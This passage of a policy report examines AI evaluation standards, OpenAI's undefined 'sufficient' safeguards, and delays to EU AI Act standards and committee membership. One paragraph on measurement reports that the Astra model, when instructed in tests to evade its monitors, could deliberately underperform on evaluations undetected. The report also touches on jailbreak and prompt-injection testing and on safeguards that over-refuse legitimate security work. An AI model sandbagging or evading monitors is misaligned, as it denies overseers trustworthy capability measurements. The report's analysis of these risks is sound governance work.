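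NIST's draft already mentions repeated trials and worst-case behaviour, but the Princeton researchers wanted both to be central. They also suggested that reliability thresholds should inform release decisions, as they do in aviation. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked for guidance on evaluations that certifiers and insurers will use. Certifiers and insurers need more than a well-documented score, because they must also decide whether the score is good enough to justify a certificate or a lower premium.

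The draft has already reached evaluators abroad. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated evaluations and links to the draft. If evaluators in several countries adopt the same methods, their practice could give "rigorous" an authoritative meaning before any law defines it.

### How uncertain is a score?

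NIST AI 800-3, from February 2026, covers the statistics of model evaluation. According to NIST's *New Report*, evaluators often confuse benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the test, with generalized accuracy, its expected performance on the wider population of similar questions.

The difference can decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a safety framework requires extra safeguards once a model can complete 20% of a certain kind of hacking task. The developer tests the model on 200 of these tasks, and it completes 36, or 18%. If the threshold concerns only those 200 tasks, and the model would get the same results again, the model is below the threshold.

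If the tasks are treated as a sample of all similar tasks, the developer has to allow for the chance that the sample was unusually easy or hard. The standard error is about √(0.18 × 0.82 / 200), or 2.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 23%. The true rate could well be above 20%, so a framework that specifies only "20%" does not settle whether the developer needs the extra safeguards.

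NIST also demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It tested the method on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method often gave narrower ranges of uncertainty than a simple average, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It can also reveal patterns that are not visible in an average. For example, a group of models scored about 83% on both a table-reading task and a logical fallacies task, but their answers to individual questions were less consistent on the logic task.

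Anyone assessing marginal risk has to make claims that one model is "safer" or "more capable" than another, and this work makes the meaning of those claims more precise. It can't show how much certainty a developer needs before release. Two companies could cite the same statistics, but a cautious one might require the whole interval to be below 20%, while a less cautious one might accept a score of 18%.

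### Monitoring and validation

Laws and safety frameworks also require developers to monitor models after release, often without specifying what to monitor. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4, begins to address this problem. NIST based the report on three workshops with practitioners and a literature review. A news brief, *NIST Maps the Hard Parts of Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* (2026), lists the report's six categories as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

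The categories could help someone interpret "adequate monitoring". For example, a developer that records crashes but never looks for attacks has clearly left out security. But the report describes gaps, barriers and open questions and sets no requirements, so an auditor could use it to ask better questions, but not to fail a developer for checking its logs monthly instead of daily.

The terms "testing", "evaluation", "verification" and "validation" also need clearer definitions, since people often use them interchangeably. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presented a draft of AI 200-2 in August and asked for comments on what these four words should mean. The draft describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's objectives. As in a decathlon, a system goes through several events, each producing data on qualities the organisation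 wants to measure.

This could help a company plan the tests and validation that Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires, but the company still chooses the events. The company that sells the screening software could thoroughly assess speed and accuracy but leave out bias against older applicants. Comments on AI 200-2 closed on 6 October 2026. A month later NIST (2026) released another draft, on the terminology of attacks on AI systems, with comments open until 18 December.

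## A worked test: what would count as sufficient safeguards?

Even with a well-measured score, a developer must decide whether the score is good enough. OpenAI faces this decision under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the most serious risks from its models. The framework's central promise is that a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability must have "safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release. If ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286, the AI RMF or NIST AI 800-1 gave "sufficiently" a settled meaning, an outsider could check whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

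The wording comes from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks, alongside the newer Frontier Governance Framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would revise the policy. In September, OpenAI still used the same wording to justify releasing its GPT-6 Astra model.

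### What OpenAI means by "sufficiently"

OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This is a much higher threshold than the 50 deaths or billion dollars in its Frontier Governance Framework.

The framework sets out a procedure for applying "sufficiently" instead of defining it. Staff list the plausible ways a planned release could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards against each. They then decide how to measure each safeguard and set an "efficacy threshold" for it. They also report the estimated residual risk and any gaps in the evidence.

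OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. It considers what the model can do, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already create. It can recommend release, request more tests or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can make it without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

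The framework gives no figure for any efficacy threshold. Its appendix suggests kinds of evidence, such as how much effort red-teamers need to succeed or how quickly staff can fix a known jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). Some of the explanations rely on other vague terms. For example, monitors should catch malicious users before they cause "an unacceptable scale of harm" and within "an acceptable time frame".

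OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented version 2 as having "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimise a risk, but AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a policy can demand more kinds of evidence without specifying how strong the evidence must be.

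Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, above "High". Version 2 calls for OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company delayed parts of Astra's training and release while it strengthened its protections. Its announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), then both described the safeguards such a model needs and concluded that Astra had them.

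OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the announcement gives no pass mark, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would have released the model at 85%. The figure also doesn't measure the failure rate of the whole product, since OpenAI adds classifiers and monitoring to the model's own refusals.

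### Five questions for four documents

EN 18286 covers high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models, so the comparison below assumes that a frontier developer uses its methods voluntarily. The EN 18286 entries are based on the October 2025 draft.

| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 | AI RMF | NIST AI 800-1, second draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it define "sufficient" safeguards? | No | No | No | No |
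| Does it set a threshold? | No | No | No | No |
| Who sets the threshold? | The organisation, within the law | The provider, within the AI Act | The organisation, following any existing rules | The developer |
| Does it give a test? | No, the organisation defines its own | No, the provider defines its own or uses another standard | No, but it calls for tests and records of them | Partly: it has advice on red-teaming but no pass mark |
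| Who checks the result? | Internal auditors, plus a certifier if the organisation wants a certificate | Usually the provider, though an authority may inspect | The organisation | The developer, unless it involves outsiders |

The outside checkers in the last row have less power over a frontier model than a reader may infer from the table. A certifier can't call a company's own limit too lax, and an authority would not judge the model by EN 18286, because the Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models.

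NIST AI 800-1 receives the only "partly" rating because its advice on red-teaming is fairly detailed. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends giving the team a clearly defined task and at least as much information as an attacker would have. If the real task is too dangerous to attempt, the substitute should be no harder, because failure at a harder task is weak evidence that the team would fail at the real one. The Institute also recommends that developers find out how much access to the model an attacker would need, from ordinary use to possession of its weights.

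Two developers could follow all of this and still reach different conclusions, because each chooses how to measure the team's success. One might count any useful answer as a failure of the safeguards, while the other counts only a complete, working attack. The institute acknowledges that there are few ways to evaluate whether safeguards are adequate under real-world conditions. It also uses the disputed word in its advice on theft, which is that a developer that depends on keeping a model secret should build it only when the risk of unauthorised access is "sufficiently mitigated".

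### Is a 3% failure rate good enough?

Suppose a developer tests a safeguard with 1,000 requests for help with serious cyber attacks, and it fails on 30, a failure rate of 3%.

The simplest formula for a 95% interval, 0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000), gives 1.9% to 4.1%. Wilson's method, which is usually more accurate for small proportions, gives 2.1% to 4.3%. A developer that followed NIST's advice on statistics would report the interval, the method used to calculate it, and the population of requests the sample represents.

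The last point matters most here. If one attacker wrote all 1,000 requests, the interval is a poor guide to how the safeguards would perform against a more inventive attacker. OpenAI tries to reduce this problem in its own tests. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker model that had not produced any of Astra's training data.

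None of the four documents specifies whether 3% is good enough. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and NIST AI 800-1, the developer sets the limit, so the safeguard passes if the developer chose 5% and fails if it chose 1%. EN 18286 would have the developer document its method, but an inspector would need another source for the limit.

Guidance for independent evaluators does not settle what counts as sufficient safeguards either. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. It also excludes tests of safeguards, even automated tests of how often a model refuses requests.

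A failure rate alone cannot show whether safeguards are sufficient, because the same 3% can correspond to very different risks. Suppose capable criminals send the model 10,000 such requests a year, so that about 300 get through. If one in 100,000 of those answers leads to a severe attack, the model contributes to about one attack every 330 years. If one in 1,000 does, it contributes to about one every three years. A developer could perhaps defend the first risk, but hardly the second. To know which risk it faces, the developer needs to estimate how many people will try and how much a successful answer helps them, and these estimates are far less certain than the 3%.

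Even an agreed limit would need a rule about uncertainty. If the whole interval has to lie below 4%, the developer fails, but it could then test 500 more requests. If the safeguard failed on 15 of them, the rate would still be 3%, but the upper end of the interval would drop to just below 4%. The developer would then pass without having improved anything. That is reasonable, since it would have better evidence, but the rule should specify in advance that more testing can change the result.

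### How IEC 61508 arrived at numbers

Engineers in other fields work to numerical limits. IEC 61508, a standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, covers equipment such as a system that closes a valve when pressure in a chemical tank gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that has to act no more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability that it fails when needed.

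| Level | Probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

For systems in frequent or continuous use, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour.

Suppose the pressure in the tank becomes dangerous once every ten years, and the company will tolerate an explosion no more than once in 20,000 years. The shut-off system may then fail at most once in 2,000 emergencies, which requires SIL 3. An engineer can design for that figure, and an assessor can check the calculation.

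The company, not IEC 61508, sets the 20,000-year figure, within the law and any limits imposed by regulators. In Britain, for example, the Health and Safety Executive has long treated a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death as the most that an industrial activity should normally impose on a member of the public. The company uses the standard to turn a decision about tolerable harm into a requirement for a piece of equipment. A frontier developer has neither an agreed decision of this kind nor a reliable way to convert one into a failure rate.

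The conversion works for the tank partly because the hazard is well defined. Engineers know what pressure the tank can withstand, what happens if it bursts and roughly who would be nearby. They also have failure data, because plants have used similar valves and sensors for decades and recorded their faults. If a valve develops a hidden dangerous fault about once in a million hours, and staff test it once a year, its average probability of failing when needed is roughly half the number of hours between tests divided by a million:

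(8,760 / 2) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.44%

That falls within the SIL 2 range. Testing the valve monthly would reduce the figure to about 0.04%, which is in the SIL 3 range, though the standard has other requirements. The calculation also depends on a stable design, since ten years of records about one valve are of limited use if the manufacturer replaces it with a different mechanism every few months.

Frontier models meet these conditions poorly. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is "net new", meaning that people couldn't already cause the same harm with older tools, so there can be little or no record of how often the harm occurs. New models arrive within months of one another, and a change in training can alter how they respond to an attack. Attackers also adapt. A criminal can try thousands of prompts and share the one that works, whereas the pressure on a valve doesn't change to exploit the valve's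 weaknesses.

The SIL 1 range of 1% to 10% assumes rare emergencies. The example had 10,000 requests a year, so the safeguard's 3% figure does not qualify it as SIL 1.

IEC 61508 calculates failure rates for hardware that fails at random, but for software it mainly requires stricter methods of design and testing at higher levels. A software bug causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, and a jailbreak often resembles a bug more than a worn valve. The IEC 62443 series, on the security of industrial control systems, may be a better model for misuse. Its four security levels describe the attacker a system should resist, from someone who causes a breach by accident to a specialist team with extensive resources.

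### Proposals for frontier AI

A limit based on attackers would suit the evidence developers already collect. OpenAI lists red-teamers' success relative to their resources as one way to assess a safeguard. A standard could require that five experienced hackers with 200 hours and ordinary access fail to get a working attack from the model. The numbers are invented, but an outside team could run the test, and the standard could raise the hours as attackers improved.

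Recent proposals would supply parts of such a standard. GovAI's suggestion that NIST use capability thresholds would help determine when a model needs stronger safeguards. The Princeton researchers' reliability thresholds would help determine whether the safeguards work consistently, and SC 42's red-teaming project could eventually provide a common method.

OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Software engineers use a similar scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of security flaws from 0 to 10. A shared scale would let companies compare a trick that produces one mildly useful answer with a "universal" jailbreak that works on many kinds of dangerous request. Each company would still have to decide how severe a jailbreak must be to delay a release, as organisations now decide for themselves how quickly to fix a flaw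 rated 7.

OpenAI has also proposed requiring structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says it hopes this documentation will develop into full safety cases. It concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new abilities emerge as models improve. A safety case would require a developer to connect its 3% failure rate to a claim about harm. A reviewer could then challenge the weakest step in the argument, though someone would still have to decide how convincing the argument must be.

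The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets conditions for the quality of evidence. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, it requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid both within the test and beyond it. These conditions don't limit the failure rate, so a developer could meet them with a rate of 3% or 30%.

### The case against fixing numbers early

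Tests for frontier models go out of date quickly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI then built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws, because it was concerned that the original's answers had appeared in the model's training data. The company has also retired two older tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, because recent models score too well on them. These tests became outdated faster than most committees could have written a standard that specified a score on them.

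A fixed number also gives developers a reason to improve the score instead of the safeguard. Besides choosing easier requests, a developer could make the model refuse almost everything about computer security, including requests from people repairing their own systems. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to obstruct some legitimate work at launch. A limit on failures would therefore need a second limit on how many harmless requests a model may refuse, and tightening either limit would make the other harder to meet.

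Measurement is also a problem if the model can influence it. In adversarial tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do badly on evaluations on purpose without being caught. OpenAI did not report this as the model's normal behaviour. Still, a threshold for dangerous capability is much less useful if a capable model can deliberately score below it.

These objections are strong against a single permanent score for the whole industry, but weaker against a limit that each developer commits to in advance, as GovAI and the Center for AI Policy proposed. Such a limit could refer to newly written requests, include a rule for uncertainty and expire with each major release. It would not need decades of failure data, because it would be meant to expose the developer's judgement to criticism and would not have to estimate harm precisely.

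OpenAI could publish its thresholds in advance without a new standard, because its staff already have to choose an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. In its framework, OpenAI promises information about the safeguards on highly capable models, but does not specifically promise to publish those thresholds. If the company had announced a limit of 2% before running the invented test, anyone could see that 3% was a failure. It could still release the model, but it would have to explain why it had changed its mind. OpenAI has already accepted a similar duty by promising to acknowledge the change publicly if it lowers its safeguards because a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable protection.

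## How long consensus takes, and what delay does to the law

OpenAI could publish its own thresholds tomorrow, but a standards committee would need years to set thresholds for every developer, because its experts have to agree on a text and national standards bodies then have to vote on it. SC 42's vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, was one of its first projects when the committee met in April 2018. ISO published it in July 2022, four years and three months later. By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and was working on another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026).

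Delays to an ordinary standard mostly inconvenience the companies that want to use it, but the European standards for the AI Act were so late that the EU postponed part of the law.

### From proposal to publication

International and European standards go through similar steps. The European times in the table include the shorter voting periods that CEN-CENELEC announced for late 2026 in *Improving the EN Development Process*.

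| Step | International standard | European standard |
|---|---|---|
| National bodies vote on whether to start the project | Usually 12 weeks | 4 weeks, or up to 8 if justified |
| A working group writes a draft | Often a year or more | Often a year or more |
| National bodies comment on an early draft | 8 to 16 weeks for each round | Optional |
| National bodies prepare for the enquiry | About 8 weeks, for translation | 4 weeks |
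| Enquiry: national bodies vote and comment on the full draft | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Final vote | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |

ISO normally gives a committee 18, 24 or 36 months for the whole process, counted from the approval of the project.

Objections can send a draft back at several points. Experts can ask their working group to reconsider how it dealt with a comment. If national bodies dislike an early draft, the committee usually writes another. An ISO enquiry fails if fewer than two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve the draft, or if more than a quarter of all votes are negative. The result of a European enquiry depends on both the number of national members in favour and the population of their countries. The Commission can also decline to cite a harmonised standard.

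Even an uncontested draft can move slowly. The experts writing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on how AI systems log events, had reached consensus by autumn 2025. ISO registered their draft for enquiry on 17 September and allowed two months for translation. National bodies then voted from 18 November to 10 February 2026, so the enquiry took almost five months.

### Three years of missed dates

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI Act standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In April 2025, their committee JTC 21 still expected public consultation on its drafts to begin that summer, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. The deadline for finished standards therefore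 passed before the public had seen the drafts.

The second request moved the deadline to August 2025, and JTC 21 missed that too. Its first draft standard for the Act, on quality management, went to enquiry at the end of October. CEN and CENELEC then aimed to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

Adam Leon Smith gives several reasons for the delay. The standards were complex, the timetable was already tight, and the standards bodies had limited resources. JTC 21 was also one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, so there were more people to persuade. The Commission had also asked for standards in some areas that had no established practice. For example, a committee on datasets has to agree on how to measure whether a dataset is representative before it can write a standard, whereas a committee on pressure valves can write down what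 good engineers already do.

The workload affected the experts themselves. In March 2025, JTC 21 published a paper with advice on managing the stress it caused.

The JRC, the Commission's research centre, pointed out in 2024 that writing a standard from scratch can take a long time and that European standards bodies could adopt work from ISO and IEC. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 showed that this shortcut was less useful than it sounds.

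Drafting seems to take most of the time. JTC 21 began its risk management standard, prEN 18228, on 9 April 2024, according to DIN (2026). ("prEN" marks a draft European standard.) The working group finished its draft in December 2025, and, according to CEN's *prEN 18228* (2026), the consultation in Finland opened on 10 May 2026. National bodies thus waited 25 months for a text to vote on. During the roughly five months after the working group finished, the Commission received the draft for review and the standards bodies considered changing its scope.

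Standards in other fields face similar delays. Smith notes that the revision of a European cement standard has taken more than a decade, and suggests that AI is harder to standardize than cement.

### The exceptional measures of October 2025

On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, postponed new JTC 21 projects unrelated to the Commission's request, even though some responded to market demand. The freeze was to last until the requested standards had completed their enquiries and the working groups had dealt with the comments.

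At a meeting on 14–16 October, the boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a final vote if its enquiry was positive. JTC 21 would then leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version.

Many of the people writing the standards objected. Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, called the decision unprecedented and reported that critics thought it broke the organisations' own rules. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that several committee members warned the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. It adds that the fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects that were proving hardest to agree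 on. A small group can settle such a dispute quickly by leaving out some of the people who disagree.

In its *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary. Each draft would still go to its working group for final comments and then to a public enquiry open to all national members. According to ETUC, JTC 21's chair also prepared an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

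The reply is more convincing about the drafting group than about the final vote. A small group could not impose its views on the national bodies, because they could still reject its text. But if a draft narrowly passed the enquiry, a standard with known faults could gain legal effect before a second version corrected them.

The enquiry soon proved useful for EN 18286, because the experts' agreement was a poor guide to what the countries would accept. The working group had agreed on the draft unanimously, but the national bodies rejected it on both voting criteria and sent 1,288 comments, as ETUC reported in February 2026. JTC 21 could not skip the final vote, and it scheduled a five-day meeting in London to discuss disputed responses to the comments.

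Skipping the final vote on EN 18286 would have saved JTC 21 at most 20 weeks, the time between the enquiry and the close of the vote. The standard would still have arrived more than a year after the original deadline.

It is harder to tell how much time the small drafting group saved. In February 2026, four months after the boards' decision, the working group still did not expect to send the drafts on datasets and bias to the Commission until 15 June. The drafts might have taken even longer without the measures.

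CEN and CENELEC have since decided that, from early 2027, they will publish any European standard directly after a positive enquiry unless the committee makes technical changes. The committee must consider all the comments first, which meets part of the earlier criticism. A committee in a hurry will still have a reason to leave a technical fault for the next revision, because correcting it would trigger another vote.

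### The standards still missing

All the standards the Commission had requested, except EN 18286, were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's researchers. The table gives the latest step for which the standards bodies or ETUC have published a date.

| Subject | Draft | Latest dated step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry from May 2026; German consultation on a bilingual text until 11 November |
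| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Due to go to the Commission in early 2026, before enquiry |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry from May to July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026, before enquiry |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026, before enquiry |
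| Technical details of logging | prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Enquiry until 10 February 2026 |

Some of these drafts were well behind schedule. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) gives 12 February 2025 as the enquiry deadline for the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, which was more than 15 months late. The cybersecurity draft was more than eight months late, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026).

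EN 18286 took about eleven and a half months to go from the start of its enquiry to citation in the Official Journal, which gives a rough idea of when the other standards might be ready. At that pace, the drafts that entered enquiry in May 2026 would gain legal effect in April or May 2027. A draft that entered enquiry after mid-December 2026 would miss 2 December 2027, the new starting date for the duties that apply to stand-alone high-risk systems.

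The draft standard on risk management matters most for the word "acceptable". According to DIN, it requires providers to set objective criteria for deciding whether risks are acceptable but does not specify acceptable levels. The company that sells the screening software may therefore wait three years for a standard and still have to justify its own limit of three percentage points.

### How late standards moved the law

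The AI Act did not make its high-risk duties depend on standards. If the EU had not changed the dates, the duties for stand-alone systems, such as the screening software, would have applied from 2 August 2026, before any harmonised standard for the Act had legal effect.

The European Parliament and Council decided that this would cost companies too much. Their amending regulation of July 2026 attributes the heavier burden to the delayed standards and to countries' slowness in setting up the authorities and assessment arrangements the Act requires. It postponed the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

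In the earlier example, about 400 older applicants a year lose a fair chance at a job because the screening software is biased. If the Act would have forced the company to remove the bias, a 16-month delay means about 530 more people lose that chance.

The delay could affect some systems for much longer. The high-risk duties generally do not apply to a type of system that is already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. If the company first sells its software to private employers in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design after the duties take effect without meeting the new requirements. The postponement gives companies 16 more months to bring systems to market under this exemption.

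### Can a slow committee postpone a law?

Critics of the EU's approach can object that it gives a private committee power over the timetable of a public law. Companies that would benefit from a delay can send experts to the committee, who can prolong the work by raising more objections. This incentive is a problem even if nobody has acted in bad faith. Smith attributes the delay to causes that don't depend on obstruction, such as the novelty of the subject and the shortage of resources.

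JTC 21 had no legal power to postpone anything, however. Parliament and the Council chose the delay, though they could have kept the August 2026 date and given small companies more help. The Commission could have prepared common specifications, but it said it had no plans to.

The postponement also protected companies that had not caused the delay. Smith gives the example of EU cybersecurity rules for radio equipment. Until harmonised standards became available in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment instead of assessing their own products. The AI Act lets most providers of stand-alone systems assess themselves even without standards, but a small company would still have had to work out alone what every vague term required.

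The Commission's original November 2025 proposal to postpone the duties would have given the committee more influence. The duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council dropped this trigger and fixed the two dates. Companies can now plan for them, and an expert who delays a draft does not automatically delay the law.

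The fixed dates will work only if lawmakers keep to them. If several standards are still missing in autumn 2027, companies can repeat the argument that succeeded in 2026. The EU would be better off deciding now what providers should follow in that case, for example by preparing common specifications to apply until a standard is ready. Under the amending regulation, the Commission is to have support measures in place "in due time", but the regulation does not specify what happens if it does not.

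### Ten doublings in three years

AI models can change a great deal while a committee works. METR, an organisation that evaluates them, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that the time horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months.

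A standard that takes three years would span ten such doublings:

36 / 3.6 = 10, and 2^10 = 1,024

Suppose the best model can handle one-hour tasks when a committee starts work. If the trend continued, the best model at publication three years later could handle tasks of about 1,000 hours, roughly six months of full-time work. That is a long extrapolation, and progress may slow. But even if each doubling took twice as long, the best model could handle 32-hour tasks by then.

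Any part of a standard that refers to a particular level of capability goes out of date at this rate. Suppose a committee decides that a model needs extra safeguards once it can complete a hacking task that takes an expert eight hours. By the time the standard appears, nearly every new model may be past that point. Each of them would still need the safeguards, but the threshold would no longer help anyone distinguish an ordinary model from an unusually dangerous one. Fixed sets of test questions, lists of known attacks and recommended red-teaming hours have the same weakness.

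Vocabulary goes out of date more slowly, mainly when developers start building a new kind of system. SC 42 began planning an amendment on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, before it had published its amendment on generative AI.

Other content hardly depends on capability. The formula for a confidence interval will be the same in 2030, and so will the reasons for recording who approved a release, reporting serious incidents and counting harm to people who are not customers. A limit on how much harm the public should bear can also last for decades, as Britain's guideline on industrial risk has.

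AI changes quickly, so test tasks should be kept out of a standard that is slow to revise, but the standard should still define "acceptable". It could set a lasting limit on harm and refer to a separate set of tests that a smaller group updates every few months. With each update, the group would also have to revise the estimate of how test results relate to harm.

### Faster routes

NIST has tried to shorten the drafting stage. In its "zero drafts" pilot, which began in 2025, NIST staff collect suggestions from anyone interested and write a preliminary text that a standards body can use as its starting point. The first subjects included documentation of models and datasets, and testing methods. A good first text could save a committee months of work, and people who cannot afford to attend meetings can contribute early. But the committee still has to negotiate and vote, and a European committee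 would also have to check that a US agency's text suited EU law.

A technical specification is quicker to approve than a full standard. ISO can publish one without the wider enquiry if two-thirds of the committee's voting members agree, and reviews it within three years. SC 42 has chosen this form for its red-teaming project. It suits a subject whose methods are still changing, because developers can use the document and report problems before it becomes a full standard. But a European technical specification cannot give a presumption of conformity, because EU law reserves that effect for European standards.

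A committee can also publish early and revise soon afterwards, which was the aim of the October 2025 measures. This works well for measurement, where a rough common method is often better than none and users find its faults quickly. It is riskier for a standard with legal effect. A provider may rebuild its records to fit the first version and have to rebuild them again a year later, and the Commission has to assess each version before citing it. People harmed by a mistake in the first version would have to wait for the second to correct it.

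AI may help committees work somewhat faster. ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) describes new guidance on which AI tools committee members may use and who is responsible for the results. A model could sort 1,288 comments by subject in minutes and suggest wording for the simple ones. Representatives would still have to negotiate when their countries disagree about how much protection job applicants deserve.

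## Who sits on the committees

To help write a European or international AI standard, an expert normally needs a nomination from a national standards body. The work is unpaid and can take years, so large companies can afford to do much more of it than consumer groups or small firms. Critics conclude that these companies shape the texts to suit themselves, but published counts differ on whether industry has a majority on JTC 21.

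### How someone comes to draft a standard

Suppose the company that sells the screening software is German, and one of its engineers wants to influence JTC 21's standard on bias. The company joins DIN, the German standards body, and pays its membership fee. The engineer then takes part in DIN's AI committee, which can nominate her to the European working group drafting the standard. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport recommended this route to experts because the group he leads needed more help, especially on managing datasets.

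In the working group, the engineer speaks for herself and her employer, not for Germany. She can propose text, comment on other people's proposals and object to them, but the national bodies vote on the finished draft. She can also influence the vote through DIN's committee, which agrees on the German position.

Her employer pays her salary, travel and hotels. A charity for older workers could also nominate someone, but it would have to find the money and time. In 2025 a draft on risk management received more than 1,300 comments and one on quality management more than 1,100, according to ETUC, and the experts had to work through them in a series of meetings.

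Few participants can keep up with the committees' work. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, draws on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards. One of them, from a non-profit organisation, waited nine months for access to the documents. Another said that about 20 people in a national committee follow the work in practice, and at most five write the standards.

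The charity could send NIST a letter about a draft without being nominated, joining anything or paying a fee. However, the NIST staff who write the drafts can disregard the letter, whereas the drafters on a consensus committee have to deal with sustained objections. When commenters asked NIST for clearer risk thresholds in AI 800-1, for example, the agency removed the practice on thresholds.

### Two counts of JTC 21

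JTC 21's list of members is confidential, a practice that features in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Corporate Europe Observatory therefore compiled its own list of 143 people by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It added people whom others' posts clearly described as members, and a few found through conference pages and similar material.

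| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together account for 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives work for European companies, most of which have only one person on the list. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each have four, Amazon has two and Google at least one.

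By contrast, the European Commission says a survey of JTC 21's experts shows that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of them. The committee's own task group on inclusiveness, which ETUC chairs, asked the experts about their nationality, gender and the interests they represent. The survey ran from 14 to 31 March 2025 (European Commission and ETUC, 2025). Only people with access to the committee's online platform can see the underlying figures.

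Two months before the survey, the European Commission accepted in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was still in the majority. It said it had no official figures, so this was probably an impression rather than a separate count.

The two counts may not conflict, because they may classify consultants differently. A self-employed consultant could truthfully describe herself as independent in the questionnaire, while Corporate Europe Observatory would count her with the consultancies. If just seven of the 24 consultants were counted as independent, companies and consultancies would fall to 71 of 143 people, just under half. Corporate Europe Observatory has a reason to group consultants with companies, because consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. Its sources suggested that large corporations use consultants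 to gain a voice in countries where they have no office.

Representatives of small businesses are similarly hard to classify. Small Business Standards represents companies, but ETUC's report on a JTC 21 meeting lists it under civil society. The published information does not show how the questionnaire classified experts from Small Business Standards.

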